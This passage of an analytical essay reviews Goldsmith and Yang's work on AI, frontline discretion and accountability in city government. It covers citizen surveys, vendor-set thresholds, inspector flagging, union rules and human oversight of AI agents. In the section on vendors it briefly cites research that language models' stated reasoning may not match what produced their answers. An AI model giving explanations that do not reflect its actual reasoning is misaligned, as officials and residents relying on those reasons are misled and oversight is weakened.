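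Goldsmith and Yang cite *Citizen-Centric Governance* (Pislaru, Vlad and colleagues, 2024), a survey with 507 sets of responses, as evidence that AI makes citizens more active. They write that it shows virtual assistants significantly increasing people's willingness to interact with public agencies, but the survey did not test this. Its hypotheses are about how familiarity, comfort and trust vary with where people live, their age, income, employment and education, and none of them compares people who used an assistant with people who did not. The survey was also conducted online, so it probably missed the residents who would struggle most with a chatbot.

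Some of the survey's conclusions are poorly supported. *Citizen-Centric Governance* lists household income in its abstract among the factors that matter, but its tables show no significant relationship between income and trust in AI tools (p = 0.511, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Pislaru and colleagues also conclude that age helps determine whether people choose a virtual assistant. They tested whether comfortable and uncomfortable respondents were equally common and whether respondents' ages followed a bell curve, but neither test relates age to comfort.

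Education was related to trust in their survey, though only just significantly (p = 0.044). *The Future of Public Administration in Romania* (Vlad, Mircea and Roșca, 2025) reports a later Romanian survey, with 255 responses, that found no significant relationship between education and interest in virtual assistants. Goldsmith and Yang cite the earlier survey when they warn that AI could favor residents who already have more education and digital skill. Their concern is reasonable, but these surveys don't establish whether AI would have that effect.

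Even good evidence that people were more willing to contact an agency would not show accountability. A chatbot might explain the refrigeration rule to the restaurant owner in Queens at midnight and tell him how to pay his fine. To hold the inspector to account, he would need to learn why the inspector fined him, put his objection to someone who could cancel the fine, and get an answer. A chatbot could help him write the objection, but only the city can give him the right to have it considered. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* likewise treats participation as involvement in policy and decision-making, which goes well beyond access to services.

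A community organization with data on fines in every neighborhood would come closer, because it could show that the city treats one district more harshly and demand an explanation. Goldsmith and Yang give no example of an agency that changed a decision in response to such a comparison.

Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that information may overwhelm residents, that privacy concerns may keep some away, and that local governments may struggle to process the messages they receive. If AI makes it easy to complain and a city has no more staff to read the complaints, each one will get less attention. Goldsmith also suggested to the Harvard Kennedy School that cities could detect neighborhood concerns early by analyzing sentiment on social media, where residents often raise issues before they complain formally. A city might fix potholes faster that way, but the people who wrote the posts would have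 no way to check whether it had understood them.

### Vendors and thresholds

Supervisors, colleagues and citizens all depend on someone being able to explain the software. Goldsmith and Yang write that when nobody can, officials can no longer question a result, override it or put it in context. Asking a language model for its reasons may not help. Goldsmith and Yang cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A caseworker who copies a model's explanation into a file may therefore be recording reasons that didn't produce the answer.

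The people best able to explain a system often work outside the government. Governments get AI through a supply chain of private vendors, government IT units and open-source contributors, and a few large technology companies dominate the research and development behind it. A caseworker might refer a resident's complaint to the IT department, which refers it to the vendor, which built its product on another company's model. Each may be right that someone else made the choice that led to the complaint.

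Treating AI as an ordinary purchase makes this worse. A purchasing department can compare prices and accuracy figures but let the vendor choose which data the software uses, which errors it should avoid most and how high a score must be to flag someone. Goldsmith and Yang, citing Mulligan and Bamberger, warn that a city can this way hand decisions about values to designers whom the public cannot scrutinize.

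The usual checks may come too early to catch the problem. The officials whom Schmitz and colleagues interviewed consulted compliance teams at particular moments, such as when starting a project or adding a feature, and did not generally treat governance as continuous after deployment. If a vendor later replaced the underlying model, such an agency might not review the change. Interviewees also found it hard to assign responsibility for projects that crossed departments, and Schmitz and colleagues expect AI agents to make this harder. The study had only six interviews, all in one country, so it cannot establish how widespread these problems are.

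Vendors have no obvious place in Goldsmith and Yang's scheme, since a vendor is not the caseworker's subordinate, colleague or client. Thomann and colleagues added the market as a source of accountability when they studied public and private food-safety inspectors in Switzerland. They found that for-profit inspectors sometimes had particular trouble reconciling pressure to follow the rules with market incentives and clients' demands. A software company may face a similar conflict, and its choices can affect every case the city handles.

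Some of those choices look purely technical, such as how to assign inspections from a risk ranking, but even a perfectly accurate ranking doesn't determine which rule is fairer. Suppose a city has 100 restaurants on its north side and 100 on its south side, with 20 unsafe kitchens in the north and ten in the south. The city can afford 30 inspections, and its software ranks the kitchens perfectly by risk. If fairness means inspecting the same share of restaurants on each side, inspectors visit 15 on each side and miss five unsafe kitchens, all in the north. If fairness means that an unsafe kitchen is equally likely to be inspected wherever it is, they visit 20 in the north and ten in the south and miss none, but northern restaurants get twice as many inspections.

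Goldsmith and Yang warn that automated systems can compress principles of fairness into numeric thresholds, turning a judgment into an optimization problem. Whoever sets the number makes a public choice, and if a vendor's engineer sets it, the city may not realize that anyone has made one. But a threshold has an advantage over an inspector's unwritten habits, because a city council can read it, debate it and vote to change it. The council can do this only if the city knows the number and kept the right to change it when it signed the contract.

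## Accountable discretion, its conditions and its reception

Goldsmith and Yang want cities to aim for accountable discretion, which they define as the ability to exercise judgment flexibly when using AI "while maintaining transparency and ethical control". In Vital City, Goldsmith describes it as letting frontline workers use their judgment while technology makes every decision "traceable, reviewable and fair".

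The journal article, like the working paper, credits the concept to Goldsmith and Crawford's 2014 book. It adds a list of conditions that a city would have to meet.

Software can make decisions traceable and reviewable by keeping good records, but even a perfect record of a city's fines wouldn't make those fines fair.

Software also cannot give city employees authority they lack. Goldsmith imagines a traffic engineer who retrieves pedestrian counts, crash data and the age profile of nearby residents in seconds, then adjusts a walk signal without waiting six months for the manual to be revised. Somebody would first have to let engineers depart from the manual, and the hard part of the reform is deciding how far to trust them.

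### Moving the trade-off curve

Goldsmith and Yang's diagram shows AI pushing the trade-off curve between discretion and accountability outward, so that a city can have more of both. The curve resembles the production frontier in economics, which marks the most an economy can produce of two goods with its existing technology and moves outward when that technology improves.

Much of the shift comes from faster review. Suppose, as an invented example, that a supervisor has time to read 20 case files a week, and that software raises this to 100 by summarizing files and picking out unusual ones. The city might then let inspectors waive fines without asking permission, because supervisors could check many more of the waivers later. This would increase both inspectors' discretion and supervisors' oversight. But if the city kept the permission rule and had supervisors read 100 files, only oversight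 would increase.

The diagram is consistent with both outcomes, because a curve shows a city's options but not which one it will pick. A city could even move so far toward oversight that inspectors end up with less freedom than before. Managers are well placed to make that choice, since they usually select the software and decide how to use it. Goldsmith and Yang recognize part of this danger, warning that AI may mostly benefit employees with technical skills, which could shift power toward managers and central offices. Their Brazilian police case, in which commanders gained a live view of patrols, looks more like such a shift than a gain for both sides.

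### The inspector who gives too many warnings

An invented example shows how much a supervisor can learn from better records. Each inspector in a city handles 100 violations a year, and inspectors typically give a warning in 20% of cases and a fine in the rest. If every violation has the same 20% chance of ending in a warning, an inspector should give about 100 × 0.2 = 20 warnings, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. One inspector gives 40, which is five standard deviations above the average. The software flags her because chance alone would produce a count that high only about four times in a million.

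The flag makes luck a very unlikely explanation, but it can't distinguish good judgment from favoritism. She may have given all 40 warnings correctly, for first lapses in clean kitchens, or she may have given only 20 correctly and the other 20 to friends. A colleague who gives exactly 20 warnings and takes a bribe for each one would not stand out.

Suppose the department flags anyone who gives 28 or more warnings, two standard deviations above the average. About three in every 100 inspectors who behave exactly like their peers would reach that threshold by chance. Inspectors who know the threshold also have a reason to stay below it. The honest inspector with 40 first lapses could stop at 27 warnings and fine the other 13 owners, even though she thinks they deserve a warning too. The health code would still let her warn them, so her formal discretion would be intact, but her felt discretion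 would have shrunk. If her colleagues did the same, the counts would bunch around 20. Software that sets its threshold from the observed spread would then flag smaller differences.

Goldsmith replies in Vital City with the example of an inspector who gives warnings at twice the rate of her peers in similar neighborhoods. He says this calls for "a coaching conversation". The supervisor would ask for her reasons before judging her, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. Goldsmith adds that accountable discretion needs clear limits on surveillance, serious investment in training and straightforward ways for residents to challenge a decision.

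The inspector may doubt that the conversation will stay friendly, because Goldsmith recommends similar analysis for catching criminals. In his co-written article on corruption, he proposes looking for employees who speed up an unusual number of license approvals for a single company. The article also points out that AI could have secretly analyzed the records of New York tax assessors who took bribes. As a safeguard, the article recommends using AI to investigate a specific person only when reasonable suspicion already exists. But this safeguard doesn't protect anyone the software flags if a statistical flag counts as reasonable suspicion.

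The license example does suggest a more useful flag. Quick approvals that all benefit one company are harder to explain as honest judgment than a high number of quick approvals. A health department could also compare an inspector's warnings with each kitchen's history. If most of the warnings went to kitchens with clean histories, that would support her judgment, but a cluster of warnings at one owner's restaurants would need explaining. This comparison requires reliable data. Goldsmith concedes that most city data sits in aging, unconnected systems, and he writes that without repairs, faster answers will be "faster wrong answers".

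### The five principles

Goldsmith and Yang offer five principles for cultivating accountable discretion, which they expect each city to adapt to its own laws, capacity, labor relations and politics. They pair each principle with common barriers and with actions that could help, such as these:

| Principle | Barrier | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to AI for staff | Uneven skills and little time for training | Audit skills, then train people for their particular roles |
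| Adaptive administration | Rigid job classifications and union work rules | Run joint labor-management pilots |
| Robust data governance | Incomplete records and old IT systems | Inventory the data and create teams to look after it |
| Human judgment | Over-reliance on automated results | Define which decisions people make and how they can override the system |
| Citizen oversight | Low public awareness of the city's algorithms | Publish plain summaries and report how the city used residents' input |

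Better training and cleaner data are largely uncontroversial, but Goldsmith and Yang acknowledge that some popular measures can become symbolic. Helsinki and Amsterdam, for example, created public registers of the algorithms they use. Such registers are typically voluntary, often omit high-stakes uses such as policing and fraud detection, and rarely give residents a way to contest anything. Goldsmith and Yang therefore care less about how many residents take part in oversight than about whether the city gives them a credible response.

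### Reforming union and civil-service rules

The principle on administration is more contentious because it holds that civil-service frameworks and union agreements "must be reformed". Goldsmith and Yang point to limits on reassigning duties and note that many job descriptions omit tasks such as overseeing data or evaluating a model. They propose that cities proceed gradually and in close dialogue with union representatives. Cities would revise job descriptions and negotiate contract clauses that allow time-limited experiments while preserving job security. Other departments could then run their own small trials.

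Government workers have reasons to be wary of AI. In *AI and Government Workers*, a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, Shorey (2025) examined uses of AI in state and local government and concluded that it can make work more stressful, devalue workers' skills, increase their individual responsibility and lower the quality of decisions. She drew on news coverage, scholarship, public documents and private discussions, so the report identifies risks but doesn't measure how common they are.

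One of Shorey's examples comes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana replaced in-person interviews for Medicaid and food assistance with self-service applications and a call center. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Many burned out and left the profession. The program did not use generative AI, so it is better evidence of how a government can mismanage automation than of what current software can do.

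Goldsmith suggests in Vital City that accountable discretion could help cities recruit tech-fluent workers. But Shorey attributes governments' recruiting problems partly to weak wage growth, which greater discretion would not fix. Worker shortages give governments a reason to use AI to operate with fewer staff. Shorey cites Idaho's head of human resources, who was looking for ways to do this for tasks such as enrolling people in state benefits.

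According to Shorey, 32% of US public administrators belong to a union. Goldsmith presents union leaders mainly as people mayors must persuade, but a union contract could also help secure his and Yang's goal that officials be able to question or override an AI system "without penalty". A clause that barred discipline based on a flag alone would let the inspector with 40 warnings enforce that protection. A city could therefore loosen its rules about who performs which task while strengthening workers' protections against discipline.

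Shorey also finds that when workers have little control over new technology, new kinds of errors emerge and workloads grow. This finding supports involving unions in designing a system, as Goldsmith and Yang's joint pilots would allow.

### Who makes the final decision

Goldsmith and Yang say human judgment "must remain the final authority". They want cities to limit AI's role according to a decision's stakes, ethical implications and reversibility. Cities should also document whether a person is "in the loop", which usually means approving each result before it takes effect, or "on the loop", which means watching the system and intervening when necessary. In Vital City, Goldsmith goes further and says mayors should demonstrate that humans remain in the loop "at every decision point". Goldsmith and Yang's approach is more practical but protects residents less, because a person on the loop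 may never look at a particular case.

Governments made similar commitments before generative AI became common. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes a Canadian directive that requires a human to have the final say on federal agency decisions likely to have a high social impact. It also quotes officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who said that supervisors had "full discretion" over the calls that an algorithm helped them screen. Such assurances give people the authority to decide without establishing whether they have the time or information to disagree with the algorithm.

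AI agents make the problem worse because they can carry out a long series of actions with little human involvement. An agent in a permit office might look up records, check plans, write to the applicant and update a database. If it handled 500 applications a day and took ten steps on each, a clerk who had to approve every step would face 5,000 approvals, with about five seconds for each in a seven-hour day. The clerk would have final authority but almost no opportunity to use judgment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that in-the-loop control degrades into rubber-stamping as volume grows.

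One alternative is to save human attention for the actions that matter most. In *ANASSA* (2026), a design for AI agents that work with spatial data, an agent proceeds automatically when a policy permits it, proceeds under conditions, or waits for a person's authorization. The policy can depend on the consequences of an action, the uncertainty involved and whether the agent is acting on external systems. When someone authorizes an action, the system records who approved it, when, what evidence they viewed and which version of the agent's plan they approved. A reviewer could use that record to spot a supervisor who approved hundreds of actions without opening the evidence.

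This design is compatible with accountable discretion, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes the policy. If the policy places a type of permit in the automatic group, nobody considers those applicants individually. Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* raises a related objection to relying on human review, which is that many troubling results come from systems that work as their designers intended, so reviewing the outputs leaves the causes in place. A clerk who overrides one bad refusal does not change the system for the next applicant.

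The people who do review decisions also need support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that they know they may override the system, train on cases where it was wrong, see how confident it is and what its limits are, and face no career penalty for disagreeing. Schmitz and colleagues expect much of this oversight to fall to the departments that use the agents, since agents produce too many events for separate compliance units to handle. Frontline workers would then have to supervise software on top of their other work, the kind of added responsibility that concerns Shorey.

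### Decisions that belong to people

Goldsmith and Yang give mostly practical reasons for human authority, such as preventing over-reliance on automation and limiting the harm from opaque algorithms. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, treats the matter as a constitutional question. He asks which decisions governments may standardize and which must stay under human control because they involve fairness, equity or rights.

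Anastasopoulos, who teaches public administration at the University of Georgia, said in an interview with Gultasli (*Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*) that democratic legitimacy depends in many ways on the idea that another human being will review your case and reason through it. On this view, a person who could lose benefits deserves a human decision even if software would make fewer mistakes. This argument would still hold if software became more reliable and easier to explain, while Goldsmith and Yang's practical reasons would weaken.

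He also warns of "automated majoritarianism", in which software handles typical cases well and unusual ones badly. Suppose a benefits agency receives 950 ordinary claims and 50 unusual ones. If its software decides 98% of the ordinary claims correctly but only 60% of the unusual ones, it makes 19 mistakes in the first group and 20 in the second. The agency could truthfully report that the software is about 96% accurate, although the unusual 5% of claims account for more than half of the mistakes.

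These numbers are invented, and the size of the gap will depend on the system. The warning applies most clearly to a risk score that uses a few standard facts about each person. A large language model can read a whole case file, including circumstances that forms don't cover, so it may handle unusual cases better. That would address the objection about accuracy but not the one about legitimacy.

Anastasopoulos favors a "centaur" model of AI in government, in which a human official makes the decision and treats the AI's prediction as one piece of information in the file. This is close to what Goldsmith and Yang recommend, but he is more worried that governments won't pay for it. State and local governments have strong incentives to cut costs, and he thinks these could lead them to automate decisions fully. He also points out that elected leaders could replace officials who might have exercised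 independent judgment with AI systems that reflect the leaders' own preferences, which would move discretion up to politicians.

His dividing line is hard to apply to ordinary city work. Almost any enforcement decision involves fairness, even a fine over mozzarella. If all such decisions need a human, cities can automate very little, and if only the most serious do, someone has to decide which those are. Goldsmith and Yang's criteria of stakes and reversibility would help with that choice but don't settle it.

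### Reception

Most of the public discussion of the article comes from Goldsmith and institutions connected with him. Data-Smart City Solutions republished his April 2026 Vital City essay, and the Harvard Kennedy School later interviewed him about the article. He and a co-author had also cited the 2024 working paper in their article on corruption.

When the Harvard interviewer asked where cities were getting this right, Goldsmith named Boston, which digitized its curbside regulations and used AI to make data easier for employees to access, and Portland, which used small pilots to build public support for regulatory changes. He gave no evidence that frontline workers in either city gained authority or that anyone reviewed their decisions more effectively, though both may be good projects.

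As of early December 2026, searches of the web and two research databases had found no independent citations or critiques of the journal article, only Harvard pages and machine-generated summaries. The searches did not cover news archives, and *Urban Governance* had accepted the article less than ten months earlier, so the lack of citations and critiques is weak evidence of what other scholars think of it.

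Mashhadi Moghaddam, Cao and Gianni (2026), in *AI for Cities*, reviewed 7,660 articles on urban AI and did not cite Goldsmith and Yang. Their review covered publications only up to December 2025, before the journal accepted Goldsmith and Yang's article. They found little research on the uses that interest Goldsmith and Yang, counting only 47 applications for decision support or monitoring among 5,441 empirical studies, or less than 1%.

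### How Goldsmith and Yang would test the idea

Goldsmith and Yang call for empirical research to validate and refine their framework. They suggest studying how much latitude officials have in their decisions, and how transparent and well justified those decisions are. Researchers would combine surveys and interviews about officials' own views with workflow records from systems such as Boston's 311 service, which handles residents' requests. These records can show when officials made a decision, who approved it and whether anyone overrode a recommendation.

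They propose three research questions:

1. How does AI used for decision support and performance monitoring change the latitude that frontline officials think they have, and how managers oversee them?
2. Under what institutional conditions does AI-assisted oversight improve or constrain professional judgment?
3. How do internal documentation and public transparency tools change the way officials and citizens perceive responsibility and legitimacy?

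Two of the questions are about perceptions, although Goldsmith and Yang criticize earlier research for focusing on perceived discretion. Workflow records can partly correct for this, but researchers need both kinds of evidence. In the case of the flagged inspector, the records would show that her warnings fell from 40 to 27 after the department introduced flags, but only an interview could establish whether she had learned to judge violations better or was trying to avoid attention. Goldsmith and Yang expect restricted access and inconsistent documentation to make the records hard to use.

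Goldsmith and Yang also look for patterns in how people use and negotiate their authority, rather than measuring accountable discretion as a score or percentage. This is sensible, because a single number, such as the low override rate in Poland's employment service, can have more than one explanation. But without some measure of both discretion and accountability, nobody can say where a city sits on the trade-off curve. Researchers could still check whether each rose or fell after a city adopted AI. If supervisors questioned more decisions while inspectors avoided any choice that might attract a question, the city would have gained accountability and lost discretion.
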